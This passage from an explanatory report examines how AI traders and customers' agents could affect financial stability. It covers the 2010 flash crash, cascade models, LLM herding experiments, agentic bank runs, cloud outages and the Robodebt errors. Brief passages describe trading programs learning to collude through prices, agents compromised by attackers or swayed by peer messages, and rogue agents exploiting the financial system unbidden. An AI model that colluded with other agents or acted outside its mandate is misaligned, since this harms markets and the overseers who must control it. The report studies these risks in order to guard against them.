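The first row assumes that AI makes investors' private estimates more accurate. That would make the third row's assumption harder to satisfy, because Hellwig's result requires shared information to be accurate *relative to* private information. Danielsson and Uthemann analyse the two effects separately and do not work out which is stronger.

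Their judgement about large shocks also rests on an argument outside the model. Firms come to trust AI because it performs well in ordinary times, when it has plenty of past data to learn from. Each crisis differs from the last, and nobody knows in advance how politicians and central banks will respond, so AI would be least reliable when its decisions mattered most. This seems right for systems trained only on market data. It is less clear for language models, which are also trained on many written accounts of past crises, although accounts of 2008 are poor preparation for a crisis that works differently.

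### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented fast sell-off happened more than a decade before firms could trade with language models. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Share prices had already fallen by more than 4% that day, amid worries about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. The firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

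This rule produced a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold a position for only seconds or minutes, bought the first contracts and soon tried to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the firm's program sell faster.

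By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts in all since 2:32, while those who wanted to increase theirs had bought about 50,000. The other 30,000 went to short-term traders who did not want to keep them. Orders to buy shares in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

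At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause was a form of circuit breaker, a rule that pauses activity automatically when a set limit is crossed. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none of them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, selling had eased, more buyers had appeared, and the price stopped falling. The main share indices had lost a further 5% to 6% within minutes, and they recovered almost as quickly.

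CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the five-second pause gave traders time to supply the orders that the market needed. CME has an obvious interest in this explanation, but FOW's account supports it. The selling program kept running until 2:51, after the price had started to rise, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. Most people could not reconsider an investment in five seconds, so the first traders to return were probably other programs.

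The pause did not repair the whole market. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the CFTC's staff found far fewer orders waiting to be filled in the E-Mini market afterwards than before. The pause also applied only to futures. At about the same time, buyers for many individual shares disappeared, and some trades went through at a penny a share.

The regulators found no market manipulation. Drum (2010), a commentator at *Mother Jones*, thought this made matters worse, because authorities can at least try to police manipulation, while a large sell order is normal. The finding came into question in 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to related offences the following year. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the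 crash.

A capable AI trader might well have noticed that the price was absurd and bought. It would be unlikely to follow a rule that ignored the price unless someone told it to. But Danielsson and Uthemann point out that high-frequency programs usually trade one security or a few closely related ones, while AI systems can act across many markets. A similar mistake by an AI system could therefore spread further, and pausing one market would contain less of it.

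### Agents built on one foundation model

The 2010 sell-off began with one firm's order, but a flaw in a popular AI model could start trouble at many firms at once. Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board analyse this possibility in a preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). The views in it are their own, not the Fed's.

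Each agent's loss can be divided into a part from a shared shock and a part from its own mistakes. Suppose the shared model fails in 3% of periods and each failure costs every agent 1 unit. If an agent's own mistakes cost it another 0.15 units per period on average, its expected loss per period is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 units.

Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the average loss in the worst 5% of periods, a measure that banks call expected shortfall. As with the lender's correlated loan errors, pooling thousands of agents averages out only the individual mistakes, which come to very nearly 0.15 in every period. The shared failure occurs in 3% of periods, which all fall within the worst 5%, so three-fifths of the worst periods bring a loss of 1.15 and the rest bring 0.15:

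(3/5 × 1.15) + (2/5 × 0.15) = 0.75.

When the agents share a model, their average loss in the worst periods is about four times the expected loss, and adding agents cannot reduce it. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with 2,048 agents gave an average of 0.752. If the agents used separate models that failed independently, this average would approach 0.18 as the number of agents grew.

Trouble can also pass from one agent to another. Let *c* now stand for the number of other agents that an average agent can affect, and *q* for the chance that it passes the trouble to any given one of them. On average, each event then triggers *β* = *cq* further events, and the critical value of *β* is 1.

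Suppose one trading agent's forced sale lowers the price of shares that eight other agents hold, and each of the eight has a 10% chance of having to sell as a result. The first sale then leads to 0.8 more on average, so *β* is 0.8. Those lead to another 0.64, and so on. The cascade dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 sales, including the first.

If the chance rises from 10% to 15%, *β* becomes 1.2. The successive rounds now average 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 sales, and the tenth round after the first averages more than six. Some cascades still fizzle out early by luck. In a large network, those that take hold reach a share *S* of all agents, where

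*S* = 1 − *e*^(−*βS*).

For *β* = 1.2 this gives 31%. In a network of 1,000 agents, a cascade that typically involved five sales could therefore reach about 310 after the chance of a forced sale rises by five percentage points. At *β* = 2 the share is 80%. Nagaraj and Lee's chapter is about agents compromised by a fault or an attacker, but the same calculation applies to forced sales if the chance of passing them on stays constant. The margin calls at the ten funds have a similar threshold, because selling grows if each round of sales causes a larger one.

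Dividing the network into separate groups limits how far an outbreak can spread. At *β* = 2, four isolated groups would cut the largest outbreak from 80% of agents to 20% if it starts in only one group. The division would not give this protection against a shock such as news about oil, which reaches all four groups at once.

Using different models helps but may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that have nothing in common except that each reacts to what the others do. An agent passes on 10% of its peers' average loss in calm periods and 60% under stress. With the same 0.15 for individual mistakes, the average loss in the worst 5% of periods is 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. The agents become correlated only because they all pay more attention to one another at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this is a conjecture about how AI agents behave under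 stress.

Bad behaviour can also spread through the messages that agents read from each other. If technical links give a *β* of 0.8 and persuasive messages add 0.4, the total of 1.2 is above the threshold, but someone who checked only the technical links would conclude that the network was safe. This assumes that an agent persuaded to act badly can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the message, the relevant figure is the larger of the two, 0.8, and the network stays below the threshold.

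All these parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating them from real markets the central open problem. Their network is also random, whereas much real trading passes through a few large dealers and clearing houses, which could spread trouble more widely or make it easier to stop. Their main policy conclusion is that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm and that institutions must limit shared dependence beforehand. This follows from their assumption that controls cannot intercept the harmful action. The assumption fits a completed share sale, but the 2010 pause helped because the exchange could hold orders before carrying them out.

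### Experiments with AI traders

Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture is about behaviour, so experiments can test it. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had already run a related experiment to test whether language models herd, that is, ignore their own information and copy other traders.

They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals in London. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal, a white or blue label, that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and adjusts after every trade. If the first trader's signal is good, that trader values the asset at 70 and should buy. If the next trader's signal is bad, the two signals cancel out and that trader values the asset at 50. The price has already risen to 70, so the second trader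 should sell. In this version, nobody gains by ignoring a signal.

In another version, the market maker, who sets the price, does not know whether there has been any news, so the price adjusts slowly and herding can be profitable. After two purchases in a row, Hansen and Lee's formulas give a price of about 58, while even a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69.

Hansen and Lee replaced the professional traders with four language models. Averaged across the models, the AI traders followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded or held back regardless of the signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the AI traders traded regardless of the signal, they tended to go against the crowd.

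This is good evidence that these models had little natural tendency to follow a crowd, but its relevance to sell-offs is limited because the experiment gives each trader a separate signal. In a real market, several funds may give the same model the same news, and all of them can then sell without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee say they do not study the effects of firms using similar models. They also cite another team's finding that language models tend to prefer the shares of large companies. If many models share that preference, it could push many portfolios in the same direction without any herding.

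Instructions also changed the results. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, the models sometimes herded, but still tended not to. Nagaraj and Lee add that these models missed most of the profitable opportunities to herd and also herded more often when it was unprofitable. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore get more herding than it wanted, some of it unprofitable.

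Reversing the colours of the signals had a larger effect. When green marked a good signal and red a bad one, the models behaved much as before. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours but still stated the same probabilities in full, about a quarter of decisions became outright errors, with models buying on bad news and selling on good. People might make the same mistake, but a flaw in a model is more dangerous than one in a single trader because every copy of the model shares it.

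The four models, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, are now old, and the experiment had only eight trading periods in each round. Results from other simulations are mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders priced an asset close to its fundamental value, according to Hansen and Lee. Those traders had full information about dividends and interest rates, which made the value easy to calculate. In contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which uses an auction based on a classic experiment on bubbles among human traders, traces how AI traders' rules of thumb combine to move the whole market. Changing the traders' prompts made the bubbles significantly larger or smaller. Because the designs differ, it is hard to say whether AI traders are generally calmer than people. Both Hansen and Lee's work and the 2026 simulation suggest that a supervisor should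 ask firms about their prompts as well as their models.

Collusion differs from herding because colluding traders hold back from competing to make more money. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Hansen and Lee report that the programs learned to coordinate their trades and earned more than they could have in a competitive market. The programs did not need to message each other, since each could learn from prices and profits. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a similar result for programs that set the prices of goods.

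Danielsson thinks something similar could happen in a crisis. One system withdraws from a market, others react to the price change and follow, and if the systems keep learning, each one's actions shape what the others learn. They might learn to absorb shocks together or to withdraw together. The collusion experiments make such coordination more believable because they show that programs can coordinate through prices alone, but they do not show that this causes a sell-off. They also involve programs that repeat the same simple game many times, whereas a language model that a fund buys from a supplier may never learn from its own trades.

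### Giving several firms the same stress scenario

A fund's records show only its own orders, so it cannot tell from them whether its competitors would sell on the same news. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that regulators connect their own AI to firms' systems and query how each would respond. The regulator would add up the responses, send the combined effect back to the firms' systems, and query them again. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise in which about 50 firms explained how they would react to the same market shock. The two researchers expect AI links to be faster and to allow more rounds than the exercise's two.

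This is only an outline of a method, but a regulator or an exchange could begin without permanent links. Each firm would connect a copy of its trading system to a simulated market, with its normal instructions and limits and a typical portfolio. The organiser would send every system the same scenario, such as a 20% jump in the oil price and a 6% fall in airline shares, and record what each one sold, how much and how soon. Only the organiser should see the orders, because competitors that share trading plans may break competition law.

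If all ten funds sell airline shares after such news, they may all be right. To find shared errors, the organiser needs pairs of scenarios that differ only in something irrelevant to the shares' value, such as the order of the headlines or the colour of a label. If eight of the ten systems switch from buying to selling because a label has turned red, they share a flaw. A false report that a careful trader would check also works, because the organiser knows the right answer, as with the planted errors in the bank's review queue.

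The organiser can then calculate the correlation between each pair of firms' orders over many scenarios. With 50 scenarios, an estimate near zero has a margin of error of about 0.28 either way, which is too wide to be very useful. With 400, the margin is about 0.10. Running 400 is realistic because simulated trades cost little. Each system should run the same scenario several times because language models do not always give the same answer. Human traders should answer some of the scenarios too, so that the organiser can tell whether the systems are more similar to each other than the people they replace are.

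Correlated first sales can set off further sales, so the organiser should estimate how far the first sales would move the price, work out the margin calls, send the new figures to all the systems and record what they sell next. If sales run at $500 million, $300 million and $180 million, each round is 60% of the one before, and at that rate total sales would reach about $1.25 billion. If they run at $500 million, $600 million and $720 million, the selling is growing and something outside the group has to stop it. The organiser can repeat the test with half the systems on another supplier's model, or with a short delay before each order, to see which change makes each round smaller than the last.

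Nagaraj and Lee suggest adding pressure to such experiments through shorter decision times, conflicting signals and prompts that raise the penalty for being wrong alone. An organiser could compare how closely the systems follow one another with and without this pressure, which would test the conjecture that agents give more weight to their peers in a crisis.

A single firm can run a smaller version of this test by giving the same scenario to the agents on all its trading desks and checking whether they try to sell the same shares at the same time. It can then repeat the test with other suppliers' models and compare the orders. This will show any correlation between the firm's own agents and give some idea of how much the choice of model matters, but it won't show what competitors have told their agents to do.

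The least reliable number in any version of the test is the estimate of how much sales move the price. Estimates from calm days are too low for a crisis, because buyers withdraw, as they did in 2010. The organiser should repeat the rounds with a price effect several times the calm-day estimate. Test results also go out of date when a supplier updates a model or a firm rewrites its prompts, so firms should report these changes to the organiser and retake the test after any large one.

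## Checking exposure to fast deposit runs, shared suppliers and cyberattacks

A bank whose customers withdraw their deposits can run out of cash even if its loans and bonds are worth more than it owes. Customers' AI agents could withdraw deposits faster than customers do themselves. Several institutions can also be disrupted at the same time when a supplier they share fails, or when attackers exploit a flaw in common software before anyone has repaired it. A manager can check all three exposures by comparing how quickly the problem would develop with how long the response would take.

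### Why the pace of a bank run matters

A bank lends or invests most of its customers' deposits and keeps only part ready to pay out. In a bank run, many customers withdraw at once because they fear the bank will fail. Even a customer who thinks the bank is sound may join in, because the last to withdraw could wait weeks for their money or lose some of it. Investors in Danielsson and Uthemann's model face the same choice.

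The bank can turn its other assets into cash, but most ways of doing so take longer than a transfer on a phone.

| Response | Rough time needed |
|---|---|
| Pay out of the bank's balance at the central bank | None |
| Borrow from the central bank against collateral already in place | Minutes to hours |
| Deliver new collateral to the central bank, then borrow | Hours to days |
| Sell government bonds | Usually until the next working day |
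| Get a government guarantee for all deposits | Days |
| Raise new capital or find a buyer for the bank | Days to weeks |

Managers can work down this list if a run is slow, but in a fast run they can use only the cash and collateral they prepared beforehand.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, suffered one of the fastest runs on record, in which people rather than AI agents ordered the withdrawals. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the American limit of $250,000 per customer. On the evening of 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

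The figures for the next two days come from the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its review of the failure. The last column compares them with the $173 billion of deposits the bank held at the end of 2022.

| Day | Withdrawals | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Over $40 billion left | 23% |
| 10 March | Managers expected requests for $100 billion more; California's regulator closed the bank | 58% |

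Customers therefore withdrew, or were about to request, roughly four-fifths of the deposits within two days.

The underlying causes were poor management and weak supervision rather than speed. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed senior managers for neglecting basic interest rate and liquidity risk, directors for not holding them accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. It also considered the bank an outlier because of its concentrated business and reliance on uninsured deposits. The review leaves out events after 8 March (Federal Reserve, *Preface*, 2023), so it is much better evidence of why the bank was weak than of how the money moved from hour to hour.

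Better preparation might have given SVB some more time. The bank had pledged little collateral to the Fed, had not tested its access to Fed loans in 2022, and could not move enough securities to the Fed once the run began. The authorities guaranteed all its deposits on Sunday 12 March, two days after it closed. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB's Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

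The fear also spread to other banks. CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs* mentions First Republic, a Californian bank that disclosed in April that depositors had withdrawn more than $100 billion. Eleven large banks had deposited $30 billion with it in mid-March to steady it, but extra time helps only if a bank can use it to fix what frightened its customers, and First Republic failed on 1 May.

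In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Marco Cipriani and two colleagues used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered a run in March 2023. Large institutional depositors drove these runs, and the banks that survived did so mainly by borrowing and then raising their deposit rates. A bank worried about AI agents should therefore watch the software that corporate treasurers use at least as closely as household apps.

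### Barr's warning about customers' agents

Barr (2026) argued in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* that AI agents could make a deposit run even faster. He gave this speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 and spoke for himself, not the Fed.

According to Infobae, he argues that customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could instead notice that another account pays more, or that a bank looks unstable, and move the money at once. TNOnline's *Fed* quotes him as saying agents could detect such signals "instantly". If many customers had similar agents, their withdrawals could produce runs that unfold in minutes, before banks can raise cash or regulators can intervene.

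A yield gap and a sign of weakness would probably lead to different kinds of outflow. A yield gap persists for months, and agents would respond to it at different times, whenever customers installed them or updated their instructions. A sign of weakness reaches all the agents in the same minute, so the outflow it causes is much closer to a run. A yield gap can also cause a run if many agents compare rates on the same schedule.

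Barr also said that large banks were already finding agents that tried to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks could not verify the agents' identity or the customers' consent. He named no banks and gave no number of incidents, so we can't tell how common this is. He asked for strict authentication, explicit consent for each action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. Consent for each action would restore part of the review window, but it would also remove much of the convenience that makes people want an agent. It would not settle who is responsible when a customer's agent makes a mistake.

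Nobody has documented a bank run carried out by customers' AI agents. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told American regulators in June 2026 that they were unprepared for one, and that with agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive. A failure within seconds would require nearly all the bank's customers to have given an agent standing authority over large sums, and every bank and payment system involved to process the transfers without delay. A run lasting minutes is more plausible, at least among customers with instant payments and high transfer limits.

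The software available to households in autumn 2026 seems to fall short of this. Meta's agent Muse can connect to bank accounts through Plaid, but World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* notes that Plaid's announcement mentioned only viewing balances, transactions, investments and mortgages, not moving money between accounts. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects that ability soon. He calculates that $10,000 earns about $10 a year in an average American current account at 0.1%, and $500 in the best account on his list at 5%.

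Slok calls the result an agentic bank run, although the customers in his scenario are not acting out of fear. He worries that banks would lose the cheap deposits they use to make loans. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money* cites a Reuters estimate that moving $3.8 trillion of American savings into accounts paying 4% would cost banks another $79 billion a year in interest, enough to wipe out the profits of 32 of the more than 500 banks in the analysis. The estimate must assume a smaller yield gap than Slok does, because with his average of 0.4% for savings accounts, the extra cost would be about $137 billion.

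When AI agents move deposits to earn higher yields, they can reduce a bank's profits without causing a run, and most of the money would remain in the financial system. A retired or veteran banker who complains about "bots" can also have a commercial motive. In Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?*, a writer with 40 years in banking notes that protecting customers and protecting cheap funding are different objectives. Yield-seeking withdrawals could still contribute to a run. If they push a weak bank into losses, other agents may withdraw deposits in response.

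### How long the cash lasts

Suppose a bank has $20 billion of ready cash and customers withdraw $25 billion at a steady pace. The cash lasts for 80% of the run (20 ÷ 25).

| | Run over ten hours | Run over twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow | $2.5 billion an hour | $1.25 billion a minute |
| Cash lasts | 8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Extra cash needed | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The bank needs the same extra $5 billion in both cases. If arranging a loan of that size takes three hours, the treasurer in the slow run can wait up to five hours before starting. In the fast run, the treasurer would have to start 2 hours and 44 minutes before the first withdrawal.

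International rules measure liquidity over a much longer period. The liquidity coverage ratio is

*liquid assets* ÷ *expected net outflow over 30 days of stress*,

and large banks must generally keep it at 100% or more. If the bank's $20 billion counts in full and the expected 30-day outflow is $16 billion, its ratio is a comfortable 125%. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the cash in the twenty-minute run would last for one 2,700th of the period in the rule.

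The ratio still helps, because a bank with more cash is safer however fast deposits leave. With $25 billion, this bank would survive both runs. The ratio's main weakness is its estimate of how much money will leave. The standard assumptions are that about 3% to 10% of household deposits and 40% of many uninsured company deposits leave within 30 days. Silicon Valley Bank faced far larger withdrawal requests in two days. American rules had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the full ratio, and the Fed later estimated that it would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022. Meeting the requirement would have left it better prepared, but surely not able to cover requests on that scale.

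A bank can add its own measure of exposure to fast runs by comparing how much money could leave in an hour with how much it could pay out in that hour. To calculate this, the bank needs the balances that AI agents can reach, the transfer limits on those accounts, and the number of customers who use the same agent. The number of customers matters because one software update could change how all their agents respond.

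Several things would slow a run:

- **Deposit insurance** gives customers with small balances little reason to flee a weak bank. It does not stop them from moving to an equally safe account that pays more. Realtid's *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* adds that a good agent would have to weigh insurance, fees and withdrawal terms as well as the interest rate. An agent that did so might spread a large balance over several insured accounts. This would cause outflows at first, but would leave the customer with less reason to run later.
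- **Transfer limits** reduce the outflow directly. Suppose agents can reach $40 billion of the bank's deposits, and daily limits allow them to move $25 billion. If every customer is at the limit, halving it cuts the outflow to $12.5 billion, which the bank can pay from cash. But companies need to move large sums to pay their staff, and a bank that lowers its limits halfway through a run may convince everyone that it is failing. It should set them beforehand.
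- **Approval by the customer** adds time for a person to think. Gulf News reports that Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted agents' access to accounts, and that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise money leaving an account. This would slow a search for yield more than a panic, in which most customers would approve at once.
- **Collateral already in place** at the central bank gives the bank more to pay out. If the central bank lends 90% of the value of the collateral, the bank needs about $5.6 billion of it to borrow the missing $5 billion.

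The collateral is probably the best protection against a very fast run, because the bank can prepare it in full before a run starts and customers need not notice. It works only if the central bank can lend within the 16 minutes, including at night or on a Sunday if customers can make instant payments then. The bank should test this with a small loan outside business hours.

### When many firms lose the same supplier

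A payment agent also needs a working computer, as does the bank that receives its orders. If thousands of firms rent computers from one cloud company or use one company's AI model, an outage there can stop them all at the same time, even if none of them has made a bad decision.

This happened on 20 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other while updating internet address records at its data centres in northern Virginia. This left an empty record for a widely used database, which the automatic system could not fix, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the database within about three hours, but other services that depended on it had built up problems of their own. Amazon took about 15 hours to return everything to normal.

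Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, received more than 17 million, covering over 3,500 companies in more than 60 countries. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax, two British banks that depended on computers in Virginia, had trouble reaching their accounts, as did users of the American payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase.

An AI supplier can fail in the same way. On 10 June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and its services were unreliable for more than ten hours. At worst, about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. The harm was modest because few firms relied on OpenAI's models for anything urgent. A bank that had replaced staff with agents would suffer more. Most firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models.

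The bakery's bank can work out its exposure from its review figures. With AI, its analysts produce 90 loan memos an hour, up from 30 before. If the drafting tool is down for an eight-hour working day, the bank falls 480 memos behind, assuming it still employs the same analysts and they can still write memos without the tool. A bank that has halved the team would fall 600 behind.

A second supplier helps only if it can keep going when the first one fails. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for about 13 minutes a year. If both run on the same cloud, and that cloud is down 0.2% of the time, they are both down for nearly 18 hours a year. The bank should ask each supplier which other companies it depends on, and occasionally switch to the backup for a few hours to see whether it works. Even that test cannot show whether the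 backup would have enough capacity if all the first supplier's other customers switched to it on the same day.

A supplier can also release an update that leaves the model running but makes it worse at reading seasonal income. This is harder to notice than an outage, and a second supplier does not protect the bank if nobody knows it is time to switch. To detect this kind of failure, the bank needs to run a fixed set of old cases with known answers through the model after every update.

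A bank cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same supplier, so regulators have to collect that information. In November 2025, the European financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the EU's financial sector, which brought them under direct oversight. The list included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI models. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that British regulators have urged firms to strengthen their plans for keeping services running.

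### Attacks that arrive before the repair

Shared software creates a related danger because a flaw in it gives attackers a way into every firm that uses it. When the software's maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw. Each firm then has to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw in its systems.

Equifax, an American credit bureau, failed to fix a known flaw in its web software in time in 2017. A patch came out on 7 March, and two days later the company told staff to install it within 48 hours, but they missed a system that handled consumer complaints. Attackers broke in through that system on 13 May, 67 days after the patch came out, and took personal data on about 147 million people. Equifax noticed the breach at the end of July. A lender that relies on credit files is exposed to such a breach even if its own software is up to date.

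Attackers have become much quicker to exploit software flaws. Analysts at Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Verizon's researchers found in 2025 that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only 54% of them. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but together they suggest a gap of about 27 days between the first attack and the fix.

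AI could cut the attackers' five days to an hour, but this would widen the gap only from 27 days to 32, because most of the exposure already comes from slow repair. A bank that could install repairs in four days would have been safe from the average attack in 2023, but would still be exposed to the faster one for four days. Banks can therefore gain a lot from quicker repairs, but against very fast attackers they also need ways to protect systems they have not yet repaired. They can restrict who can reach such a system, disconnect it temporarily, or limit how far an intruder could get from it.

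The number of flaws may matter more than the speed of each attack. Suppose a bank can install 20 repairs a week and receives 15. If AI helps researchers and attackers find more flaws and the bank starts receiving 40 repairs a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week, as it did with the loan memos. Banking Exchange mentions banks' concern about how Anthropic's Mythos model might affect cybersecurity worldwide. CNA reported that Barr's November speech also mentioned AI-assisted attackers, as well as rogue agents that might exploit weaknesses in the financial system without anyone directing them.

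A cyberattack can also start a deposit run. If customers cannot log in, or hear that someone has stolen their data, they may withdraw their money as soon as the service returns. Their AI agents might withdraw it for them, and might act on a false report that an attacker planted.

### Using AI to respond faster

In a February 2025 discussion, Barr described an "arms race" in which AI helps fraudsters and attackers get into financial systems and helps banks keep them out (Garza, 2025, *Key Fed Member Says Financial Institutions Need to Understand Full Potential*). He wanted banks to invest in staff skills and research to keep up or get ahead.

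Fraud detection is the easiest case, since software can check a transfer in the fraction of a second before the money leaves. A fraud model can also detect that many customers have begun sending money to the same few banks, which would give the treasurer an early warning of a run. But the bank has to plan for false alarms, because if the system mistook thousands of genuine customers emptying their accounts for fraud and froze their transfers, it would make the panic worse.

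In liquidity management, AI can forecast the day's withdrawals and track which assets the bank could pledge. In the twenty-minute run, an automatic alarm that goes off after two minutes leaves 14 minutes before the cash runs out. A treasurer who sees a report every half hour may learn of the run only after the money has gone. The alarm is useful only if the bank has already arranged the loan. There is also some risk that the treasury agents of several banks will all stop lending to a struggling competitor at once.

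Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports that Bank of America analysts expect banks to build their own AI tools, which would reduce the risk from customers' agents. This is plausible when customers are about to leave for a higher yield, because a bank could automatically offer them a better rate. A better rate is much less likely to persuade customers who think the bank will close within days.

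The evidence on repair is more concrete. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

Writing a repair is only part of a bank's work, though. Suppose a bank takes two days to find the affected computers, five to test the repair and six to install it, and also waits up to seven days for a weekly approval meeting. If AI cuts the finding and testing to one day, the repair can still take 14 days instead of 20. The bank could save more time, up to seven days, by letting a manager approve urgent repairs on the day they are ready.

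A bank should not skip testing repairs to save more time. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, airlines and hospitals, and many firms needed days to restart theirs by hand. A bank can install a repair on 1% of its computers, wait an hour to see whether they still work, and then continue with the rest. This uses very little of the time it has gained.

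## Checking how errors spread through public bodies, courts and insurers

A faulty rule in a benefits office is harder to notice than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed computers immediately. A wrong letter looks like a correct one, and the person who receives it may take months to object. By then the office may have sent thousands more.

Faster output can also overload the people who have to read it. Someone with a chatbot can produce a 60-page legal claim in an evening, but the court has no more judges than before to handle such claims.

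### One rule, thousands of decisions

The best-documented mass errors come from Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system and the American insurer Cigna. All three used older automation based on fixed rules rather than generative AI.

The Australian government began Robodebt in July 2015 to recover benefits that it thought it had overpaid. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging. The department spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

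Suppose a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so she was entitled to the full amount. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, which gives her an assumed income of A$1,000 a fortnight and cuts her entitlement to A$50. This creates a debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and she has to find old payslips to disprove it. Averaging was roughly accurate for people with steady earnings, so it failed mainly for casual and seasonal workers.

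An Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was running. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and go on raising others in the same way. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero after the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

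Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud by claimants. The agency was short of money and had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, so the agency often accused people without all the information it needed. Lawsuits against the agency also described a rule that spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much like Robodebt's.

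Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the 93% in that title comes from a state review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in another batch of about 28,000 cases, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. Staff seem to have had some part in many of these cases, whereas the computer had decided the earlier ones alone. If so, human involvement helped, but nearly half of the accusations reviewed were still wrong.

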